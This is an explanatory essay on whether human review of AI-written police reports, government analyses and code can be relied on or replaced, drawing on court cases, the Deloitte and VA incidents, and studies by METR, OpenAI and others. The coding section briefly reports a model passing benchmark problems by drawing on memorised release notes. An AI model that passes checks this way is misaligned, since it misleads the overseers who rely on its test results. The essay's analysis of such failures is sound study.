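In Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon says that Draft One includes safeguards such as mandatory human decisions at crucial points. Without the AI drafts, though, departments have little way to show that those decisions improved the reports. Phoenix's long list of measures for its pilot includes overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend writing, but not the accuracy of the reports.

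Saved drafts would still only show what officers changed. The number of corrections wouldn't show whether officers caught the errors, because an officer could make 20 and miss the one that matters, or make none because the draft was accurate. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of reports against the recordings.

### What a missed error can do in court

A police report affects a case long before trial. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told ASIS International, an association for security professionals, that reports help determine whether prosecutors bring charges and whether someone stays in jail. They are also often the basis of a plea deal. Most American criminal cases end without a trial, so nobody may question the officer under oath about the report. A defendant may accept a deal before anyone has compared the report with the footage.

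Some departments limit the tool to less serious cases. Fresno, California, began by using it only for misdemeanours, and Kent County restricts it to non-violent offences. This reduces the harm an error can do in any one case, but these are also the cases where lawyers probably have the least time to examine the drafts. Ferguson thinks AI-assisted reports could have a disproportionate influence on plea deals for misdemeanours.

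To get a search warrant, an officer gives a judge a sworn statement of facts that establish probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that a search will find evidence of a crime. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the US Supreme Court allowed defendants to challenge false statements in these documents at a hearing. To get the hearing, a defendant must make a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and the statement must have been necessary for probable cause. If the defendant then proves that the officer lied or was reckless, the court removes the false statement, and the warrant fails if the remaining facts do not establish probable cause.

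Honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness do not meet this standard. Suppose an officer had copied the invented threat from the Australian test into a request to search the suspect's home. The judge might have approved the search only because of that threat. But if the officer had failed to notice that it was false, the defendant would probably still lose the challenge.

When a warrant is challenged over a false statement, many courts ask whether the officer had serious doubts about the statement or obvious reasons to doubt it. An officer who trusts the tool has no serious doubts, so that trust both lets the error through and makes the warrant harder to challenge. A defence lawyer could argue that signing an unread draft is reckless, especially if the officer's training warned about invented facts. The lawyer would want the original draft and a record of how long the officer spent on it to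 support that argument.

Judges have begun to ask how AI contributed to reports. In a November 2025 opinion in a case about immigration enforcement in Chicago, federal judge Sara Ellis described footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a narrative for a use-of-force report from a short description and some images. She wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the video. Use-of-force reports depend on what the officer perceived and why they acted, which ChatGPT could not have known from a sentence and a few pictures.

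Her remarks do not bind other courts. As Police1 notes, an appeals court later vacated her preliminary injunction, after the underlying dispute had become moot. She said only that ChatGPT might explain the discrepancies, and agents can also write inaccurate reports without it.

In November 2026, Arizona court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released the driver with bloodshot eyes because he could not find probable cause in the trooper's Truleo-assisted report. The report ended with a statement that all its facts came from the trooper's own account. Fenzel pointed out that this account was not in the file, so he could not tell which parts the AI had written. Prosecutors later pursued the case. The state police told reporters that troopers have to check drafts against camera recordings and that supervisors review them, according to Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses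 AI*.

Later that month, Fenzel considered a domestic disturbance report that an officer in the town of Gilbert had written with Draft One. He found probable cause for two misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight because he did not know how much the AI had contributed. He rejected the felony charge mainly for lack of facts showing a fear of imminent injury. In ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, Gilbert's police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns.

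Fenzel did not accept the officers' signed statements as proof that the reports were reliable. However, his approach has the side effect of penalising officers who disclose their use of AI, while an officer who pastes notes into ChatGPT without saying so avoids this scrutiny.

The county's prosecutors sent police agencies a draft disclosure stating that the officer supplied all the facts and used AI only for help with things like grammar and organisation. That could be accurate if the officer asked a model to tidy their own notes. But Draft One takes the facts from a transcript and writes the first version of the report, so an officer who signed this disclosure could be making a false statement about how the report was written.

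### Four responses from lawmakers and prosecutors

California and Utah allow AI-assisted reports under certain conditions. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse them, and Connecticut has paused their use statewide.

| Place | Rule | What a reviewer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | The report must disclose AI content, and the author must certify that they checked it | Notice that AI was involved |
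| California | The report must name the AI program and carry the officer's signed verification. The agency must keep the first draft as long as the final report | Notice, and a way to see what the officer changed |
| King County | Prosecutors do not accept narratives produced with AI | An account the officer wrote unaided, if the officer complies |
| Connecticut | AI-assisted reports are on hold over concerns about accuracy | The same, while the pause lasts |

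Utah's 2025 law, Senate Bill 180, requires officers to certify that they have checked their AI-drafted reports. This adds little for officers using Draft One, who already sign an acknowledgement in the product. The certificate may make officers more careful, since a false one could damage their credibility in court, but it gives a judge no new information about whether the check took place.

California's Senate Bill 524, which became law in October 2025, goes further by also requiring an audit trail that shows who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. Before the bill passed, the EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply because it discarded its drafts. California agencies can therefore use Draft One lawfully only in a version that keeps drafts. A defence lawyer there should be able to find out whether a disputed sentence came from the model. However, the law does not require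 anyone to compare a sample of reports with the recordings, so an agency can comply without learning its error rate.

King County's prosecutors said in their memo that they did not fear new technology and hoped AI reports would become reliable. According to DonanımHaber, their concerns included drafts that mixed up witnesses' names or placed officers at scenes where they had not been. An officer who signed such a report would have trouble as a witness in that case, and perhaps in later ones.

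A ban avoids these errors but also loses whatever the tool does well, and officers make mistakes in reports they write unaided too. A ban is also hard to enforce. If 92 experienced supervisors did no better than chance at recognising AI-assisted reports, prosecutors in Seattle probably can't recognise them reliably either, and will have to depend on officers to tell them.

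## What has happened when governments relied on model-written analysis?

A police officer who checks a draft report was at the incident, but an official who receives a policy report can often check it only against the sources in its footnotes. Governments have published several reports that cited sources that did not exist. Agencies have also used language models to choose contracts to cancel and to prepare questions for people claiming benefits, and one US department plans to use them to draft regulations.

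### The Deloitte report in Australia

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte had to check whether the system followed the law and the department's policy. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The final report is dated 4 July 2025.

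The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's computer code. Deloitte disclosed two further uses of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Near the end of the job, Deloitte's team had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the report's references. For the references, the team gave the model the full source list, the draft citations and instructions to follow a style guide.

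Deloitte had prepared a proposal on the risks of the code analysis, and the employment department had assessed it before agreeing. The references apparently had no such scrutiny, perhaps because that task sounds clerical. The finished report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that apparently doesn't exist, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney.

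A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, who raised them with the department on 22 August. Storyboard18 names Christopher Rudge as the academic who identified them as hallucinations. Deloitte's reviewers had already looked at the AI output, and the firm said everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking such output against the sources. The reviewers corrected some errors but missed others. The errors they found should have led them to check every reference.

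If the source list given to the model was accurate, comparing it with the list that came out would have exposed the invented books. The problem with the Carney article was harder to catch. Deloitte had cited it to support a recommendation about the system's design, but according to the journalist's message, the article argued against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Someone who looked it up could have corrected the title and still left a source that did not support the recommendation.

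The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) disputed Deloitte's statement to the finance department that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. It said Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI. It asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the contract, and later confirmed that Deloitte would repay it.

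Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a new review of the whole report. The review corrected the references and found errors in the AI-shortened summary of the court case. Deloitte said that none of this affected its findings, which may be true, since an analysis of computer code does not depend on a book about administrative law. But the department had paid for independent assurance, and it now had to rely on Deloitte's judgment of its own work.

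The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations described the September changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. It replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make more corrections, according to the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The notice does not say what these corrections were, so they may have had nothing to do with AI, but they were still needed after a review that Deloitte had called comprehensive.

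### Other reports with invented sources

Deloitte had a similar problem in Canada, where its health report for a provincial government attached real researchers' names to studies that did not exist, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). A reviewer who knows the field may find such a reference more convincing, because the name is familiar and the topic fits. The Independent, a news outlet, exposed the false citations in the 526-page report, according to *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. The Canadian government has since changed its contract terms so that bidders must disclose every intended use of AI.

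The Trump administration's May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited some studies that did not exist and misattributed others. The Washington Post found the marker "oaicite", a trace of OpenAI's tools, in dozens of the report's footnotes (George 2026, *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*). The markers are strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find or format sources, but they do not show whether it also wrote the argument. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", and a revised version appeared within hours, which was enough time to replace references but hardly enough to re-examine every claim that depended on them.

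South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, after opening it for public comment. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* reports that the news site News24 found at least six invented articles among the draft's 67 academic references. The journals were real, but their editors confirmed that they had never published the articles. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Researchers at a German university found a smaller share of bad references in one of the 2025 reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, where 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect.

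A quick check would probably have exposed both problems. A reviewer who looked up 20 of South Africa's 67 references at random would have had about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six invented ones. Checking 20 random footnotes in ENISA's report would have given about a two in three chance of finding an incorrect one. Finding one invented source is a good reason to check all the others.

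Some of these mistakes were predictable. The in-house tool that Deloitte used in Australia ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. George cites a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 per cent of the references in the literature reviews it wrote, and a 2025 test in which GPT-4o invented about one in five. Deloitte's team had given the model a source list, so it should have invented far fewer, and newer models that can search for sources may also do better. But in the 2025 test GPT-4o invented more references on specialised subjects, where a reviewer is least likely to recognise them as false.

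Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports what may be the most serious recent case, in which a federal judge found that the US health department had based its teen-pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. According to the article, the citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and the department had none. This does not prove that a model invented them, because people can invent references too. But a writer who asks a model for a citation is likely to get one that looks suitable, whether or not the evidence exists.

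### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

In early 2025, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had tens of thousands of contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, wrote an AI tool to find ones the VA could cancel. He had no experience in government or health care. He started on 17 March and finished a first version the next day, according to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation that obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts.

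The tool gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract's value, then labeled whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. He instructed the model to spare direct patient care and to flag work that VA staff could easily do, but he did not explain how the VA operates or which contracts it must have by law.

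ProPublica analysed the instructions with experts in AI and government procurement. The model had flagged internet services for VA offices as too far removed from patient care. It had also flagged another contract as probably administrative, although it found none of the details it was searching for. That contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. A person who read the whole contract would have seen that it called the lifts critical safety devices.

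Lavingia and his colleagues revised the instructions, but ProPublica found that every clarification prompted by past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Correcting only those errors will tend to make the model flag too many.

The errors in the contract values were easy to spot. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37.4 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times, without opening a contract. The correct values were also available in public databases. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors, so someone checked at least part of the output.

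It is much less clear how well anyone checked the decisions to cancel. Lavingia said he had given his list to VA employees and that no contract ended without human review. The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decision. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff had sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. If the same limits applied to the AI list, reviewers who knew a contract was essential could have had too little time or space to explain why.

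The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of them among those the VA had cancelled. One paid to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Chance could account for much of this overlap, which limits what it shows about the tool's influence. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts and was reviewing 76,000. If it had picked 600 at random, about 16 would have been on a list of 2,000. The true overlap may be much larger than two dozen, though, because reporters had no reliable list of cancellations. ProPublica later reported that two senators had complained that the list the VA gave Congress was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

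GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, points out that the VA had also not disclosed using AI to help choose which contracts to cancel. Contractors and hospital staff who wanted to challenge a cancellation therefore had no reason to ask whether the model had processed more than the first few pages.

### Drafting and reviewing regulations

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, citing department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini. It produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency publishes a planned rule for comment. One employee recalled that the document lacked the text that would become law.

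According to people who attended, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that staff would deal with any hallucinations. One employee took this to mean that they would be proofreading. Proofreading can catch a wrong date or a clumsy sentence, but it is much less likely to reveal that a draft rule on gas pipelines omits a hazard.

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the department wanted rules that were "good enough". He wanted a complete draft ready for White House review within 30 days of the original idea. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to check the drafts.

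These are mostly plans. An employee told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which had not yet been published. Two technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim that it was leading the government's use of AI, and one called the claim marketing.

Ascher (2026) argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that an agency should not use a model's output where checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. An agency lawyer can check whether a proposed rule fits one court decision, for example, but would struggle to verify a claim that it fits every relevant decision. Ascher also argues that the number of people available to review drafts should limit how many drafts an agency generates. If ten reviewers each need ten working days to check a draft properly, together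 they can finish an average of one a day, while a model that takes 20 minutes per draft could produce 24 in an eight-hour day.

The same problem arises when agencies use models to read public comments on proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, and the transportation department uses one to sort comments by subject and tone, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Agencies must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't.

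Ascher suggests testing a model on comments from past rules that staff have already analysed, or checking its summaries of new comments against a sample that staff consider significant. Either test would give an error rate, but how reassuring a low rate is depends on how the analysis will be used. If staff check 300 random comments and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 200 mistakes in 20,000 comments. That many mistakes would hardly affect an estimate of how many people support a rule, but one of the mishandled comments could contain the only warning that the rule would make a type of brake unsafe.

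He also recommends asking a model the same question more than once and trusting the answers more if they agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than he implies because the answers are not independent.

### A trial with unemployment claims

Colorado's labour department tested a model before relying on it. Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with the state and the US Department of Labor on a tool for unemployment benefit claims (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Adjudicators, who decide these claims, often need more information about why someone left a job. If a claimant mentions unsafe staffing, for example, the adjudicator has to find out whether the problem was serious enough to justify leaving. Several rounds of questions to the claimant and the employer can take weeks.

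The tool suggested topics to ask about and then drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator chose. It did not recommend whether to pay the claim. The researchers adapted a fairly small open model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, using 46,000 examples based on questions that experienced adjudicators had written. The model ran entirely on state-controlled systems, so claimants' data never left them.

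Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, using the tool one week but not the next. The order was random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and they produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the department's quality team and senior management then compared drafts for the same claim, without knowing whether a person or the model had written them.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It sped up some easy cases, but on complex ones the adjudicators spent the saved time editing. Officers in the Manchester police trial may have had the same experience with their reports. Adjudicators asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it, but the reviewers saw no significant difference in quality. All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful and six said they would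 use it regularly, so a satisfaction survey alone would have strongly favored buying it.

A comparison with the department's old files would also have favoured the tool. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the department's original ones in 54 per cent of 90 comparisons and preferred the originals in 31 per cent, though the result is uncertain with so few comparisons. But when adjudicators in the trial worked without the tool, reviewers preferred their questions to the originals by an even wider margin, 56 to 26 per cent. These adjudicators may have been better than average, or they may have worked more carefully because they had no backlog and knew that someone would judge their work. If the department had compared the model only with its old files, it would have credited AI with an improvement that people also achieved without it.

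Magesh and colleagues argue that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and so would probably help an overloaded office. The comparison is a little too generous to the model, because reviewers in their study preferred the adjudicators' unaided work. The claim that it would help an overloaded office is more plausible. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment benefits that American states paid on time fell from 90 to 52 per cent, and an office in that position might benefit from a decent first draft even if a careful expert wouldn't.

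The trial gives some reassurance about automation bias. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged in only 22 per cent of cases and almost never discarded it completely. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones, so the edits were substantive. But the researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so the trial can't show how many mistakes the adjudicators would have caught. Adjudicators might also edit less after a year with the tool and with a backlog of claims.

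Two of the adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the questions these two wrote with the tool, which seemed to bring them up to their colleagues' standard. If that held more widely, claimants' cases would depend less on which official handled them. But the finding is based on two people whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers, so it needs a larger trial.

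The trial did not measure whether the final decisions on claims were right. That matters because decisions made without AI are often wrong. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 per cent of refusals of US food assistance are incorrect. A tool that helped officials ask the right questions could do a lot of good, even if it made some mistakes.

### What the better-run uses had in common

The cases differ in the model's task, what people could compare its output with, and how much checking the organisation had arranged.

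| Use | Model's task | What could reveal an error | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report, Australia | Complete and format references, and shorten a summary | The source list and the original works | A review that missed several errors |
| VA contracts | Judge from the first pages whether the VA could cancel a contract | The full contract, and staff who knew the service | Several reviews, according to the VA |
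| Transportation rules | Draft most of a regulation | Law, evidence and specialist knowledge | Staff would correct the drafts |
| Colorado benefit claims | Suggest questions for an adjudicator | Blind comparison with other people's questions | A randomised trial before any live use |

A narrow task with a clear right answer is easier to check, but someone still has to check it. Deloitte's references were the narrowest task of the four, and anyone with the source list could have checked them. Questions for a benefit claimant have no single correct version, so Colorado had to create a standard by paying six experienced people to make 1,598 comparisons. It also had adjudicators handle the same claims without AI, and learned from this that the tool added little.

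The harm a mistake could do also varied. A poor question in Colorado could waste a claimant's time or delay a payment, but an adjudicator would still have to read the answers before deciding. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software for a much riskier task, identifying fraud. According to Magesh and colleagues, the system falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. It predated today's language models, but an agency that let one make accusations with as little checking could cause similar harm.

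Four cases cannot prove that planned checking led to better results. Colorado also had volunteers, outside researchers and no deadline, while the VA had 30 days. An agency in a hurry is likely to have both a worse tool and a worse review, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the outcome.

### Why the scandals do not give a failure rate

Dividing these few failures by the thousands of AI uses that US agencies report would not give a meaningful failure rate, since most of the failures became public only because an outsider looked.

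The publicly known cases could make model-written analysis look either more or less reliable than it is. Invented references in published reports are unusually easy to expose, because anybody with a search engine can find out that a cited book does not exist. A misleading summary in an internal briefing may never reach a person who could recognise the problem. Agencies that use models well also rarely make the news.

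Researchers have made more progress with academic papers. ABP Live cites a study in *Nature* which found that more than 2.5 per cent of papers published in 2025 had at least one reference that a model may have invented, up from 0.3 per cent in 2024. A government could estimate its own rate of invented sources by looking up the references in a few hundred randomly chosen reports. Someone would have to read the sources to count real ones that do not support the claims they are cited for, as in the case of Carney's article.

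## Can tests and AI reviewers replace human review of code?

Software teams can test code by running it, which isn't possible with the argument in a policy report. They therefore automated much of their checking long before language models existed. If automated validation can safely replace rigorous review in any field, it should be able to do so in software.

A developer who wants to change a program usually edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, which starts the project's automatic tests. Each test runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with what the developers expect. A test for a tax calculator might enter an income of £30,000 and fail unless the program returns the right tax. A colleague then reads the change and either asks for revisions or approves it. After approval, someone merges it into the main version, and the team later releases it to users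 along with many other merged changes.

Tests can repeat the same checks thousands of times, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. A colleague reviewing the code may notice that nobody tested a negative income, that the change solves the wrong problem, or that the next developer will not be able to follow the code.

### What a passed test leaves out

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares tests with human review on the same code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task and had written tests that the agent did not see.

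The agent's code passed all of these tests in 38 per cent of runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its pull requests and concluded that all of them needed more work before the projects could merge them. Of the four that had passed the tests, none included adequate tests for the new code, three had documentation problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work took.

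The tests were still useful. All 11 pull requests that failed them had a fault in the core function, compared with one of the four that passed. But problems with documentation and formatting were about as common in both groups, so passing the tests was evidence that the code worked, but of almost nothing else. These comparisons are rough because only four pull requests passed. Both projects also have strict standards, and a small company might accept code that they would send back.

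METR's researchers had previously judged the code themselves, so for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) they recruited four people who maintain three other open-source projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies have used to compare their models. A model gets a description of a problem and the project's code, and its solution counts if it passes hidden tests.

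METR estimated that about half of the solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some had only stylistic faults, but others broke another part of the program or did not solve the problem at all.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them, rejecting about 15 changes that an earlier reviewer had approved. METR's estimate allows for this by treating 68 per cent as a perfect score, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50. The disagreement may partly reflect changed standards or the artificial setting, in which maintainers could not run the usual tests. Even so, a team that replaces a colleague's approval with tests is giving up a signal that is noisy too.

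The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may need less correction. The result still matters for a manager who plans to merge whatever passes the tests, because skipping review removes the comments that would have led to a better second attempt.

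### When the test is wrong

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 problems (59.4 per cent).

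In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would have failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

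These percentages apply to problems that a strong model had struggled with, so they overstate the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, that share would be 16 per cent. METR's maintainers, however, found only one case among 27 problems in which the tests had rejected a solution worth merging. Both results can be right, because a solution can work correctly, fail an unfair test and still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept.

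Some models could also pass by relying on material they had seen in training. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of the benchmark's problems or official solutions, which shows that their training had included some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of them, its reasoning drew on the software's later release notes to identify a setting that the hidden tests required.

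OpenAI had already tried to prevent these faults when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove the bad ones. It now recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken as well. OpenAI's explanation, which also applies to ordinary projects, is that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests may wrongly reject a different solution to the same problem.

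For a team using coding agents, a test that is too lenient is more dangerous than one that rejects correct code. Wrongly rejecting code is mostly a nuisance, since somebody will eventually investigate the failure, but when a lenient test passes faulty code, nobody has a reason to check it.

### A company that doubled its output

Even where a company keeps human review, faster coding can leave reviewers with more code than they can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

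The company reached the goal in ten months. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Because it also had more developers, its total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

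| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

If the shares and the total volume cover the same periods, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. The unreviewed share grew from 11 to 32 per cent, and the total number of pull requests also grew greatly.

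The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. An approval without comment does not prove that nobody read the code, since a good ten-line change may need no comment. But it's hard to believe that the extra code was so much better that it needed no extra discussion.

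Review declined for all code at the company, not only code written by AI. Developers who still wrote all their code by hand would also have had to compete for busier colleagues' attention. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-authored changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also attracted 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review.

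Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations with public AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share held steady as coding agents spread. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among the contributors who automated most, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, though it had been only about 50 per cent before the tools arrived.

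*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports much less review in its sample of open-source projects, where 79 per cent of merged pull requests that a person wrote with AI had no review or comment from anybody else. Contributors with little previous responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A maintainer would normally want to check a newcomer's changes more closely, because a newcomer is less likely to know what else a change might break.

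### What flat revert rates can show

Despite the thinner review, the company's merge rate hardly changed and its revert rate stayed flat. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused problems. If code quality had suddenly collapsed, developers would probably have reverted more changes, so the flat revert rate is good evidence against such a collapse.

It is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. For a defect to show up as a revert, somebody has to notice it, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix. The revert rate caused by defects is

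R = d × n × v

where *d* is the share of merged changes with a defect, *n* is the share of those defects that people notice during the study, and *v* is the share of noticed defects that they handle with a revert. Suppose that 4 per cent of changes are defective, people notice half of the defects and revert half of those. The revert rate is 1 per cent. If the defect rate doubles to 8 per cent but people notice only a quarter of the defects, the revert rate is still 1 per cent.

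This example is invented, but thinner review could itself lower *n*, because developers who have read less of the code are less likely to recognise a subtle fault in it. Users report a crash whether or not anyone reviewed the code, but they are less likely to report a slightly wrong total or a security weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

The number of reverts can also rise even when the rate does not. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer increased 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer increased 1.8 times. Bug fixes per developer increased 2.6 times, which could mean that the new code had more bugs or that AI helped people clear an old backlog. The researchers could not tell which because they had no records of what each fix was for. They did check whether developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix within a week or two of merging AI-written code,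 and found no sign of it. But that test covers only fixes by the same developer in the same project, so it would miss any made by a colleague.

The merge rate is even less informative, because it measures how often changes pass a check that itself changed during the study. The rate was 91 per cent before and 85 per cent at the end, but late in the study the company began to let some pull requests through on an AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues say that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability, and that they cannot rule out harm to quality.

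A better study would take a random sample of merged changes from before and after the mandate, hide the dates, and have experienced developers look for defects in both. This would be expensive, and the developers would disagree with each other, as METR's maintainers did. But it would measure defects in the code itself, including ones nobody had noticed.

### More code than releases

If people still have to check code before it ships, writing code faster should increase the amount of finished software by less than it increases the amount of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier and compared how much each group's activity changed.

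Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (recorded sets of related changes), worked on 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had mostly risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. MIT Sloan, in a September summary of the paper, adds that there was no matching rise in user reviews.

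Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with an economic model in which code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is finished output, *X* is the amount of code and *H* is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, all starting at 1. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. With unlimited code it would never exceed 1.26. If human work doubled as well, output would reach 2.27. In a company like this, hiring another reviewer could be worth more than buying a faster coding agent.

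The data do not show that review in particular is the bottleneck, since somebody also has to decide what to build, design it and persuade people to use it. A count of releases may also understate progress if each release now contains more. A bottleneck at review can also be a sign that review is working, because a team that rejects poor code will ship less than it writes. The company that He and colleagues studied kept increasing the amount of code it merged by letting more of it bypass human review.

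### How AI reviewers work

When someone opens a pull request, an AI reviewer sends the changed lines to a language model, often with some surrounding code and the project's rules, and asks the model to look for problems. The model's replies appear as comments beside the relevant lines. Some teams let the code's author decide how to respond, while others require a fix or accept a report of no problems in place of a colleague's approval.

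Even a mediocre AI reviewer can help, because it responds within minutes and can look at every change. At the company above, no colleague reviewed 32 per cent of changes, so for those the alternative to an AI reviewer was no second reader.

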